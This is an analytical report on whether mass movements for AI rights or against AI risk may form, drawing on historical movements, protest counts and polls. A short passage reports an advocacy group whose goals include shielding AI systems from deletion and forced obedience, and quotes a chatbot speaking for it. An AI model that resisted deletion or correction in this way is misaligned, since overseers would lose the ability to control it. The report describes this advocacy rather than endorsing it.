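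Slavery in the colonies continued. Campaigners founded a new society in 1823 and eventually sent Parliament petitions with more than a million signatures. A large uprising in Jamaica in 1831–32 made slavery harder to maintain, and electoral reform in 1832 removed many of its defenders from the Commons. Parliament passed an emancipation act in 1833. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and made most of those it freed keep working for their former owners until 1838.

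The public mobilized much faster than the law changed. The campaign grew from one committee to 390,000 signatures in five years, but took twenty years to win its first major goal and forty-six to win emancipation. The 1807 law also passed without a petition drive on the scale of the one in 1792. A forecaster in 1793 could have correctly recognized that a mass movement had formed and still badly misjudged when the law would change.

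The movement would also have fallen short of the demonstration cutoffs for a mass movement, because its supporters signed petitions and boycotted sugar instead of marching. A forecast for AI rights should therefore count petitions and boycotts too, though signing online takes much less effort than signing at a town meeting did in 1792.

The antislavery movement is the strongest evidence that allies can form a large movement, but they did not win alone. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a best-selling autobiography in 1789, and enslaved people in the French colony of St. Domingue had freed themselves by 1804. Enslaved people could testify, escape and revolt, and their British supporters had little doubt that they suffered.

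### Movements with weaker results

Most of the other movements the institute studied achieved less. Fair Trade, an ally-based movement that asks shoppers to pay more so that poor producers earn more, won wide awareness and approval, but this did not lead to widespread changes in what people bought. Certified goods make up a small share of world trade, and certification standards seem to have fallen when large companies joined.

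Campaigners for prisoners' rights in the United States won their main victories in court, where prisoners themselves brought many of the lawsuits. Conditions improved slightly, but the number of prisoners grew and punishment became harsher. Harris adds that the lawsuits may have encouraged the government to build more prisons. A similar campaign for AI systems could win better treatment for each system while companies ran more and more of them.

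The anti-abortion movement is larger and better organized than either. The institute's study of it suggested that an alliance with the leaders of an established organization can bring substantial resources, even if ordinary members do not share the cause. The researchers then looked for the same effect in the American campaign against the death penalty, but found that formal support from religious leaders did not necessarily bring much practical help from them or their congregations.

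Animal advocacy has lasted longest. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and early campaigners often argued that cruelty to animals made people cruel to each other. Harris cites an estimate that advocates now spend roughly $165 million a year worldwide on farmed animals. In 2016, the largest American groups put 46% of their resources into changing public opinion and diets, and 7% into policy and law. Animal farming remains an enormous industry, so a practice can continue for generations despite durable organizations that oppose it and widespread sympathy for those it harms.

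These cases include failures, which makes them less biased than a list of victories, but they leave out every group that never gained organized allies. They can help predict what an AI rights movement would achieve if it formed, but they provide no base rate for whether one will form.

### Harris's comparison of the cases

In 2021 Harris looked for patterns across these studies and several by other researchers. Harris scored each movement on 43 metrics, including its success, its positions on strategic choices such as confrontation, and a rough impression of how it divided its resources among tactics. The success score was the average of four others: change in institutions, change in individual behavior, change in public opinion, and acceptance by the institutions the movement targeted. Harris scored the American and European branches of the antislavery and anti-death penalty movements separately.

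Movements tended to succeed more when they spent more on education and changing attitudes, and less when they spent more on corporate campaigns. Changes in public opinion were correlated with changes in individual behavior. Harris relied on a close reading of the cases to assess the link between public opinion and law. Public opinion sometimes helped to change laws, but laws also changed without public support, and policymakers' attitudes mattered more. Harris adds that broader research on lobbying is mixed on whether high salience makes legislation harder to pass.

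Harris bases the advice to start with credible professionals on campaigns that did better when such groups acted before the general public joined. Members of Parliament led Britain's abolition committee. The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1833, began with mass persuasion and grew quickly, but Harris finds that American campaigners won no victories for slaves until they changed their approach. Their final success owed much to the Civil War. In the campaign against the American death penalty, recent efforts led by judges, lawyers and European institutions did better than earlier grassroots campaigns in the states. Alternatively, professionals may prefer to join causes that are already likely to succeed, in which case their early support would predict success without causing much of it.

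### What the correlations can support

Harris measured association with Spearman's correlation, which ranks the movements on two metrics and compares the rankings. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a movement's two ranks and n is the number of movements. The result runs from −1, when the rankings are exact opposites, to 1, when they are identical.

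With ten movements, Σd² will average 165 if two metrics are unrelated, which gives a correlation of zero. For a positive correlation to pass the usual 5% test, Σd² must be 58 or less, so ρ must be at least about 0.65. A real correlation of 0.5, which would be strong for social data, would pass only about 30% of the time, and the estimate would then be too high because it would have to be at least about 0.65. Harris acknowledges that the test misses many real relationships, and so treats a nonsignificant result as no evidence either way.

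False positives are the opposite problem. The 43 metrics form 903 possible pairs, and testing all of them at the 5% level would produce about 45 significant results even if no metrics were related. Harris did not test every pair, so the actual number of false positives is unknown. Harris also left out some significant correlations that looked especially misleading because of confounding or methodological problems. That may have removed some errors, but it also makes the remaining results depend partly on Harris's expectations.

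Harris rated each movement's tactics already knowing how it had turned out, which makes it easy to see good strategy in the winners. The movements also influenced each other, so the ten scored movements may be fewer than ten independent cases. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison visited British leaders to learn from them, and the British campaigner George Thompson toured the United States. Anthis and Anthis warn that such contacts weaken the evidence from later countries.

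Harris describes the statistics as one input for clarifying thought, and a forecaster should give them about that much weight. The observation that laws can precede public support is more reliable, because a few clear examples are enough to show that this is possible.

### Animals as a precedent

In their 2025 paper *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Lucius Caviola, Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch applied the animal case to AI. They argue that psychological, social and economic factors shape whether people regard AI systems as conscious. If so, forecasters cannot predict public attitudes from the scientific evidence alone. Krawczyk reviewed the paper for general readers in *Weekly Psych Update*.

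The treatment of animals clearly shows the economic factor. The animal advocate Leenaert argues that people think more clearly about beings they do not use, and find it easier to protect them by law. Lawyers asked New York's courts to recognize Happy, a zoo elephant, as a legal person. Some judges were sympathetic, but the request failed in 2022, partly because granting it would have had such large consequences for society. By Leenaert's reasoning, the best time to protect AI systems is before businesses depend on using them without restriction, and that time has probably passed for many businesses.

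Dependence matters less for protections that cost little. Harris found that companies give in more easily when a product makes up a small part of their profits. Stopping a few users from tormenting a chatbot costs a company almost nothing, while forbidding it to delete models or make them obey instructions would threaten its whole business. The animal precedent therefore suggests early rules against gratuitous cruelty and strong resistance to limits on ordinary use.

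Intuition is a less reliable guide to AI than it was to animals. *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that philosophers once dismissed animals' expressions of emotion as reflexes, and that later evidence supported the common-sense view that animals have feelings. The same common sense makes it easy for software that imitates human behavior to mislead people. *Uncharted waters* describes what Birch and Kristin Andrews call the gaming problem. A dog's yelp is evidence of pain because dogs have no reason to copy human signs of pain, but a chatbot's complaint is much weaker evidence because developers often design AI systems to produce human-like output. Animals also share basic human needs such as food and safety, and nobody knows what a language model's equivalent would be.

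### Campaigns that already exist

The largest mobilization around a particular AI system began on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap.

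Lai found that posts describing the change as coercive more often used the language of rights. Lai calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst" of collective protest in the abstract, but acknowledges in the methods section that the study can support only an association. Complaining that a company has taken away a choice is also close to claiming a right to choose, so some of the association may come from how Lai defined the categories. The rights belonged to users, one of whom wrote that being able to pick whom to talk to was "a basic right that you took away."

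*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, using 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. This time OpenAI went ahead despite the larger protest. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to the model. About 12% made claims about rights and welfare, a category that mixes the rights of humans, users and AI systems.

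At most 12% of the posts, and probably far fewer, were therefore about protecting GPT-4o for its own sake. This figure is provisional because Wu used another OpenAI model to classify the posts and has not yet checked the coding of demands against human judgment. The campaign was also small. Its 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

Keep4o still matters for the forecast because users' attachment to an AI system could give an AI rights movement the personal grievance it would otherwise lack. But the users' interests can conflict with the system's. A user who wants a companion available at all hours may object if it gains the right to refuse or leave.

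A few people already campaign on behalf of AI systems. Crouse (2025), in *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*, reports that Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights in December 2024 after conversations with a GPT-4o chatbot he called Maya. According to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*, the group claimed three human members and seven AI members, too few to be a mass movement. It does not assert that all AI systems are conscious. Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?* quotes the chatbot as saying that the group "stands watch, just in case one of us is." Its goals include protecting such systems from deletion and forced obedience. Stanford CodeX's *United Foundation for AI Rights* reports that the group was still active in August 2026.

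The autumn 2026 petition *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards* was a response to a project whose public description called it an "AI torture chamber." The project's developers had manipulated representations of pain and pleasure inside language models. The petitioners ask for oversight of such experiments and for systems that can withdraw from abuse. They argue that AI systems might have welfare and that cruelty toward them teaches people to accept cruelty. Early animal campaigners also used the second argument, which applies even if the systems feel nothing.

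The most concrete protection so far came from a company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* announced a ban, effective November 12, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models (quoted in Shanklin 2026, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*). Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research remain allowed (Goa 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). Some Claude models have been able to end abusive conversations since August 2025. The ban fits Harris's finding that institutions can act before the public demands it, and it places very little burden on the company. But a company can withdraw a policy far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

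### Who speaks for an AI system

Unlike animals, chatbots can describe their own treatment in words, fluently and to millions of people at once. An AI rights movement could therefore gather moving testimony much faster than the animal movement did. But developers influence chatbots' statements about themselves. According to Goa, one Claude model gives itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious, and an Anthropic researcher's estimate in 2025 was 15%. Their agreement adds little evidence, because the model's answer may reflect its training. If another company trained its models to deny having feelings, those denials would be no more informative.

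Developers' choices about their models' responses could therefore greatly affect public concern. A company that sells companionship has a reason to make its chatbots seem to care about their users, but also a reason to avoid demands for rights that would restrict the product. *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* argues against designs that create such confusion, but it also predicts that some experts and users will reasonably regard future systems as sentient while others, just as reasonably, treat them as objects. If that happens, people will also find it hard to agree on what counts as honest design.

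Expert disagreement about AI consciousness makes it harder to follow Harris's advice to begin with credible professional groups. In *AI & Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) predicts that society will have to decide how to treat thousands or millions of possibly conscious systems before science can settle whether they are conscious. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* discusses a survey in which experts gave a 73% probability that digital minds will be created. But a professional association that expects such minds to exist someday may still not know whether to protect a particular chatbot now.

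Professionals could agree on precautions without agreeing on whether AI is conscious. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, notes that scientists have usually assumed animals lack consciousness until evidence shows otherwise, and suggests that the reverse assumption may often be better for both science and ethics. If professional bodies adopted that default for AI, advocates would no longer need proof before asking for modest protections. Public concern could also rise without professional support. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a separate work from Schwitzgebel's, argues that people will probably keep perceiving consciousness in AI even if experts come to agree that current systems are unlikely to have it.

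Opponents of AI rights have organized early. The Patriot Post's *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* (2026) calls Anthropic's policy part of a campaign to make people treat AI as conscious and describes it as an attack on human dignity. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea of conscious AI, according to Goa. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026) argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious and that granting them personhood would be disastrous. One of its concerns is that legal personhood would make AI harder to control. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. People who worry about AI risk may therefore oppose AI rights, so forecasters should not assume that growth in one movement will help the other.

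Campaigns for particular models also have little time to succeed. British antislavery campaigners worked for twenty years to win their first major law, whereas GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT 641 days after its release. By Wu's count, posting declined gradually afterward. An organization that wants to outlast a single model would have to persuade users attached to that model to care about its successors, even though many of them joined the protest to reject those newer models.

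## Protest counts, and the places where no protest formed

Researchers compile protest event data by trying to list every protest, including the forgotten ones that historians tend to overlook, and recording each one's date, place, organizers, demands and turnout. Koopmans and Duyvendak used such data to compare anti-nuclear movements. Forecasters can use them to see whether protests are growing and reaching new places, which polls can't show. The protests described below all concern AI risk. The largest campaign on behalf of an AI system, #keep4o, took place on social media, so researchers who count street protests would miss it.

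### How researchers count protests

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a joint project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, collects public reports of protests in the United States and publishes its data monthly. It grew out of Jeremy Pressman and Erica Chenoweth's attempt to estimate attendance at the Women's March on January 21, 2017. It has also worked with a volunteer group whose software searched for protests every day. Anyone can submit an event, but they have to supply a checkable source or explain how they counted the crowd. Some people count heads in photographs, and others hand out flyers and see how many are gone. Multiplying a crowd's area by its density is quicker but rougher, because observers can easily disagree about whether there were one or two people per square meter, and the higher figure doubles the estimate.

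The consortium counts marches, rallies, riots and civil disobedience, but not meetings, panel discussions, fundraisers or town halls. Much of the argument over data centers takes place at local government meetings, so the data would omit three hundred residents at a hearing to stop a data center but include two dozen people with placards outside a technology conference. The data also omit boycotts. QuitGPT, a campaign to stop using ChatGPT, has reported millions of pledges, according to Dada's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). About three dozen people came to a QuitGPT protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in early March 2026, Platformer reported in *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

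Lists that depend on news reports have a further bias, because editors are more likely to cover a protest if it is large, violent, close to the newsroom or about something already in the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 small protests about AI take place every year. If reporters cover 10 of them in a year when the subject is obscure and 40 in a year when it is prominent in the news, the recorded number quadruples although the actual number is the same. Something like this has probably happened with AI. According to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026), the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. In September 2026, a San Francisco television station covered a protest of only about two dozen people, in Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

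Reporters often repeat the organizers' estimate of a crowd, and organizers have a reason to round up. A comparison over time is therefore safest when the same kind of observer made both counts.

### Twenty communities that had reason to protest

Even a complete list of protests would leave out the places where nobody protested. The sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to fix this in *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012). Between 2006 and 2011 they studied 20 American communities where developers had proposed major energy projects. Federal regulators had judged that each project posed a significant environmental risk and required a formal review. The researchers chose communities that had a reason to protest, whether or not anyone did.

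Only one of the 20 communities produced a movement, and McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, calls it short-lived and very tame. That community held 24 of the 28 protests. The other 19 held four in total, or about one for every five communities. Nobody was arrested or injured.

Unlike most figures in this field, the 5% base rate (one case in twenty) comes from a sample that includes places where no protest formed. It is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. It is also a rate for single communities. If 1,000 towns faced similar projects and 5% of them mobilized, there would be 50 local movements, and a newspaper reader might reasonably think that people were protesting all over the country.

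The official level of danger poorly predicted where people would act. In almost a third of the communities, residents came to see the project as a source of jobs and economic stimulus. McAdam concludes that people respond to threats they have come to recognize together, and that this recognition doesn't follow automatically from the facts. A 1982 experiment by William Gamson and two colleagues supports this. They paid 33 groups of strangers to discuss a legal dispute between an oil company and a gas station owner. The person running each session increasingly pressed participants to make statements that favored the company, until it was obvious that the research was a front. Just under half of the groups resisted.

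McAdam argues that people who agree about a threat also need an organization to act through. Winning over an existing organization, which he calls social appropriation, is easier than building a new one. For example, many observers thought of the Black churches that supported the Montgomery bus boycott as conservative institutions concerned with the afterlife, and their ministers had to persuade congregations that staying off the buses was a Christian duty. McAdam suspects that the status of the person asking matters more than the wording of the request, but admits that there is almost no research on what makes social appropriation succeed.

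The war with Iran is a recent national example of concern without mobilization. It was deeply unpopular in the United States, but no mass peace movement had appeared by October 2026, according to Berrigan's *Where Are the Iran War Protests?* (2026). Yet the No Kings protests against President Trump in June and October 2025 were among the largest single-day demonstrations in the country's history, by the Crowd Counting Consortium's figures. A forecaster who knew only that the war was unpopular and that Americans had recently protested in huge numbers would have overestimated the chance of an antiwar movement.

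### The 3.5% figure

Activists who set a turnout target often choose 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States. The target comes from the claim that no government has withstood a challenge from that share of its people mobilized at a peak event. Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024) explains how far to trust that claim.

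The figure comes from a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan published in 2011. All the campaigns had "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing a government or winning territorial independence, according to the Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved all its stated goals within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Chenoweth measured participation at the largest single event, not total attendance over the campaign.

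Bahrain is the clearest exception to the 3.5% threshold. Its 2011–2014 uprising failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most of the nonviolent mass campaigns that succeeded never reached 3.5%, so the threshold is neither sufficient nor necessary. Even a perfect record would have been weaker evidence than activists tend to assume. If a hypothetical 20 campaigns had passed the threshold and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

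A huge crowd is also usually a sign that many more people sympathize at home, and that wider support may explain much of a campaign's success. Organizers who set out to reach the number could assemble the crowd without the support. Chenoweth points out that the campaigns in the data took place before anyone had heard of the rule, and that nobody knows whether it will hold once people aim for it. Success rates for both violent and nonviolent revolutions have also fallen in recent years. The sample has since grown to 628 maximalist campaigns from 1900 to 2019, according to *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, but these are still campaigns to remove governments or change borders.

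Chenoweth warns that the findings may not apply to reform movements, and they fit AI particularly poorly. Chenoweth argues that mass participation works because it disrupts the economy, shows how widespread sympathy is and persuades members of the elite to change sides. A government can fall if its soldiers and officials stop obeying it. An AI company depends much less on protesters, unless they are its employees, and its foreign competitors don't depend on them at all. But a movement that wants a law does not need to bring down a government, and European opponents of GM crops won without mass demonstrations. A cutoff of 100,000 marchers is useful for deciding whether a mass movement about AI exists, but a forecaster can't use that number, or 12 million, to predict whether the movement will win.

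### Marches against AI companies

Turnout grew slowly after the two-person protest of 2023. In September 2025 a handful of activists held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, a tactic that depends more on commitment than on numbers. By 2026 the larger marches were drawing hundreds of people.

The best-known American series is called Stop the AI Race. Its protesters ask the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing the development of more advanced models if all the others credibly do the same. On March 21, 2026, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Protesters marched again on July 11, when some reports put the crowd at 200 and others at 400. Two eyewitness accounts don't settle the number, since the local journalist Hunter wrote "hundreds" in *Photos*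 (2026) and the writer Robin Sloan, who took part, wrote "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026).

September 2026 was a good test of whether alarming news leads people to protest. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. On September 17, at the height of the attention, Torrez saw about two dozen people at a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference. The next day a group marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative website, calls the group small but vocal.

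The drop in turnout from the July march to the Dreamforce rally may partly reflect timing, since the rally took place on a Thursday morning and the March and July marches were both on Saturdays. Turnout was higher at the next large Saturday event, PauseAI's rally on November 21, which drew around 1,000 people and which the group described as its largest so far. Two weeks later, hundreds joined the London march organized by Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, a British group that wants more democratic control over AI.

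| Date in 2026 | Protest | Reported turnout | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | March past offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | Up to 500 | Organizers, quoted by Platformer |
| Early March | OpenAI headquarters, San Francisco | About 36 | Reporter for Platformer |
| March 21 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Dada |
| July 11 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | 200 or 400 | Conflicting reports |
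| September 17 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 24 | Torrez |
| November 21 | PauseAI rally | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| December 5 | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds | Mills |

The September surge also gives a rough estimate of how many people who sign up go on to march. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, and everyone at the November rally came from that surge, then at most one new supporter in twenty marched. The true share was probably lower, since some of the marchers must have been involved already. The upper bound is close to the one in eighteen that Klandermans and Oegema found among Dutch opponents of cruise missiles.

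### Extrapolating from the marches

It is tempting to fit a growth curve to these numbers. Joseph Miller, who was one of the two people at the 2023 protest and now directs PauseAI's British branch, told Foot that the group had grown along an exponential curve. If turnout doubles every T days, then after t days a march that began with N₀ people will have

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the higher count for July is right, turnout in San Francisco doubled from 200 to 400 in 112 days, so the doubling time T is 112 days. At that rate, growing from 400 to a million would take log₂(2,500) = 11.3 doublings, or 1,264 days, and turnout would reach a million in late December 2029. If the lower count is right, turnout did not grow, and the projection never reaches a million.

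| Counts used | Doubling time | 100,000 marchers | 1 million marchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in March, 400 in July | 112 days | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| 200 in March, 300 in July | 191 days | December 2030 | August 2032 |
| 200 in March, 200 in July | None | Never | Never |
| 200 in March, 1,000 in November | 106 days | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| 500 in February, 1,000 in November | About 9 months | 2031 | 2034 |

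The row for March and November agrees well with the top row, but it may not confirm the faster growth, because it compares a Stop the AI Race march with a PauseAI rally and the two groups may draw on different supporters. The bottom row starts from the organizers' own figure for February and shows much slower growth. Adding the Dreamforce rally would turn most of these curves downward. A disagreement over 200 people in the count for one afternoon in July moves the forecast from 2029 to never, so the calculation is mainly useful as a reason to be wary of any doubling time quoted for AI protest.

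The method would be unreliable even with a better count. Early marches draw on people who already care a lot and know each other, and each further doubling has to reach people who care less. But some very large protests did not grow by steady doubling. In the weeks after October 7, 2023, the Crowd Counting Consortium logged 420 pro-Palestinian protests in more than 180 American cities and towns. Organizations with members and experience could respond at once to a war that dominated the news. If AI protest becomes a mass movement, it could easily do so through a similar jump, and the size of the marches in 2026 would have given little warning.

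### Are data center protests about AI?

Protests against data centers already happen in far more places. About 200 people marched on Virginia's state capitol in February 2026. On July 18, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states. *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026), published that morning, reported at least 125 planned locations and described the protests as the first coordinated national effort of their kind. Activists organized events across Washington State on October 4 (KIRO 7, *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday*, 2026), and Stop Dirty Data Centres called two days of action across Europe in early November.

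The July 18 protests probably pass the cutoff of 100 places for a mass movement, unless many of them shared a city, as four of the Washington events did in Seattle. To reach a total of 100,000 people, the 142 protests would have needed to average 704 people each. If they were all the size of the Virginia march, the total was about 28,000. The protests were also less widespread than the largest American ones, such as those in 2018, when students and their supporters demonstrated against gun violence in more than 4,400 locations.

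Local opponents seem to get results. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. But developers also delay projects for other reasons, such as waiting for a grid connection, and a list of contested projects leaves out proposals that residents welcomed or ignored, a flaw that McAdam and Boudet set out to avoid. Measuring how often data centers provoke protest would require a list of every proposal. At the 5% rate from the energy study, it would take about 2,800 proposed sites to produce 142 local movements. The comparison is loose, since one protest on a national day of action is much less than a movement, but it suggests that data centers may be provoking more opposition than energy projects did. One plausible reason is that a finished data center employs few people, so it is harder to present as a source of jobs.

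Engelfried argues in *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026) that a new movement against data centers is growing and winning in both Republican and Democratic areas, and cites New York's statewide moratorium as evidence. Some organizers deliberately link data centers to AI itself. Down With Data Centers, in *Join a global action against Data Centers*, calls them the "central nervous system of the entire AI project" and blames AI for job losses, surveillance and automated weapons. It plans protests around the world for January 23–24, 2027. On November 15 it announced actions in "dozens of countries" in one statement and in nineteen countries in another.

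The case for this view is strongest where established organizations have joined in. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* announced a walkout for October 20, 2026, and listed Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Food & Water Watch. Early social appropriation would look like this. A union or an environmental group can bring members who would never have gone to a march about extinction. But it can also agree to be listed as a partner and do nothing more, so the number of nurses who walk out is much better evidence than the number of partners.

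The other view is that these are disputes over where to put an unpopular building. Yoder's *Climate activists take on a new foe* (2026) describes a climate movement that has stalled elsewhere and found new energy in local fights against polluting, power-hungry facilities. Many of the same people might have opposed a gas plant on the same site. The activists in Washington State wanted a moratorium on new data center construction, which they could win completely while companies trained the same models in Texas or abroad. Counting only events where the organizers' first demand mentions AI would exclude the Washington protests but include the December march in London, because Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls on the government to regulate AI.

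Siting disputes can grow into broader opposition. McAdam and Boudet devote a chapter to communities that first opposed liquefied natural gas terminals near their own homes and later became part of regional movements against them anywhere. Opposition to data centers has clearly broadened in this way already, since it includes residents of 42 states. Extending it from the buildings to the models trained in them is a bigger step, because a resident who worries about water and electricity bills has no particular reason to care how capable the next model is.

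A merger would also have drawbacks for both sides. Sloan joined the July march because it had one clear demand that companies could conceivably meet, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Most of the people Platformer interviewed outside OpenAI used AI regularly, and several were loyal to a competitor's chatbot. Their worries ranged from data centers' use of water to autonomous weapons and human extinction, and the reporter doubted that these people formed a coalition.

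For now the siting explanation fits the numbers better. Two months after protests in 142 places, a rally against AI companies drew two dozen people in the city where several of those companies are based. The January protests will be more informative if reporters ask participants whether a data center is planned near their home. If most participants come from towns with no project, or from towns that have already defeated one, the grievance is no longer only about having a data center nearby.

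## Repeated polls on worry about AI

Most people who worry about AI don't protest, so protest counts miss them, but polls can include them. Most polls on AI are repeated cross-sections, which survey a new sample each time and so show only the net change in opinion. If the share who worry rises from 37% to 52%, 15% of the public may have started worrying while nobody stopped, or 40% may have started while 25% stopped. People who worry steadily are probably easier to recruit to a movement than people who waver, but forecasters can't use the totals to determine which kind a country has.

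The polls below all measure concern about AI risk. Concern for AI systems themselves needs other evidence, such as the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey.

### A line or a step

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, has asked respondents six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The first three columns of results come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last two show what a straight line and a single step would give for the share who are more concerned.

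| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | Line (%) | Step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 38.8 | 37.5 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 42.0 | 37.5 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 45.1 | 51.3 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 48.2 | 51.3 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 54.5 | 51.3 |
| 2027 (forecast) | | | | 57.7 | 51.3 |

The best-fitting line rises by 3.1 points a year and predicts about 58% in 2027. The step is flat except for one jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it predicts about 51%. The step fits the surveys better, since the squares of its yearly errors add up to about 3, compared with about 82 for the line.

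The step has an unfair advantage because its date was chosen after seeing the results. The other four possible dates give totals between 143 and 221, all worse than the line's. A fairer test uses only what a forecaster knew at the time. A line through the first four surveys predicted 58% or 59% for 2025, and the result was 50%. A line through the first five predicted 57% for 2026, and the result was 52%. The average of the available results from 2023 onward would have been off by less than two points both times.

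The remaining errors under the step are also about as large as chance would produce. The 2026 sample of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). If the other surveys were about as precise, sampling alone would produce a total squared error of roughly 3. The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is therefore weak evidence that concern has started growing again.

Heavy news coverage of AI is the most likely cause of the jump between 2022 and 2023, though the timing alone can't prove it. Pew finished its 2022 interviews in mid-December, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and began the next round at the end of July 2023. A change in wording doesn't explain the jump. In 2021 Pew described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures, and it later dropped the description, but the 2021 and 2022 results differ by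 only one point. The public's idea of AI probably changed too. Dreksler and colleagues call AI a "varied and shifting concept", so even identical questions may measure somewhat different worries in 2021 and 2026.

The two forecasts for 2027 are more than six points apart, so the next survey should distinguish between them. A result of 51% or 52% would be the third in a row to fall well below the line. A result of 58% would rule out a lasting plateau, but it wouldn't show that concern grows steadily, because another sudden jump could also produce it. Such a jump is a real possibility, since Pew's last interviews were in June 2026, before September's stories about AI agents hacking companies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a more recent poll, from September 18–21.

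### Movement beneath a flat total

Concern has been flat overall since 2023, but not within age groups.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | −2 |

Pew Research Center emphasizes the rise in concern among young adults, a majority of whom are now more concerned than excited about AI for the first time. Concern fell almost as much among people aged 50 to 64. Age groups have wider margins of error than the whole sample, but the share of this group that is more concerned than excited fell in every survey after 2023, from 59% to 56%, 52% and then 47%.

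About five-twelfths of adults under 30 in 2026, those aged 18 to 22, were too young for the 2021 survey. If the share who are more concerned than excited had stayed at its 2021 level of 31% among the rest, it would have to be 89% among these newcomers to bring the group's total to 55%. That is hard to believe, so many young adults must have changed their minds. Finding out whether they will change back would require a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly.

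Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but now Democrats are more worried. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the shares were almost equal, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later they were 49% and 56%. The gap between the parties shifted by 20 points in three years, while the national share ended where it began.

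Partisan loyalty probably explains some of this, since President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, promotes AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar change in confidence that the US government can regulate AI. But loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president.

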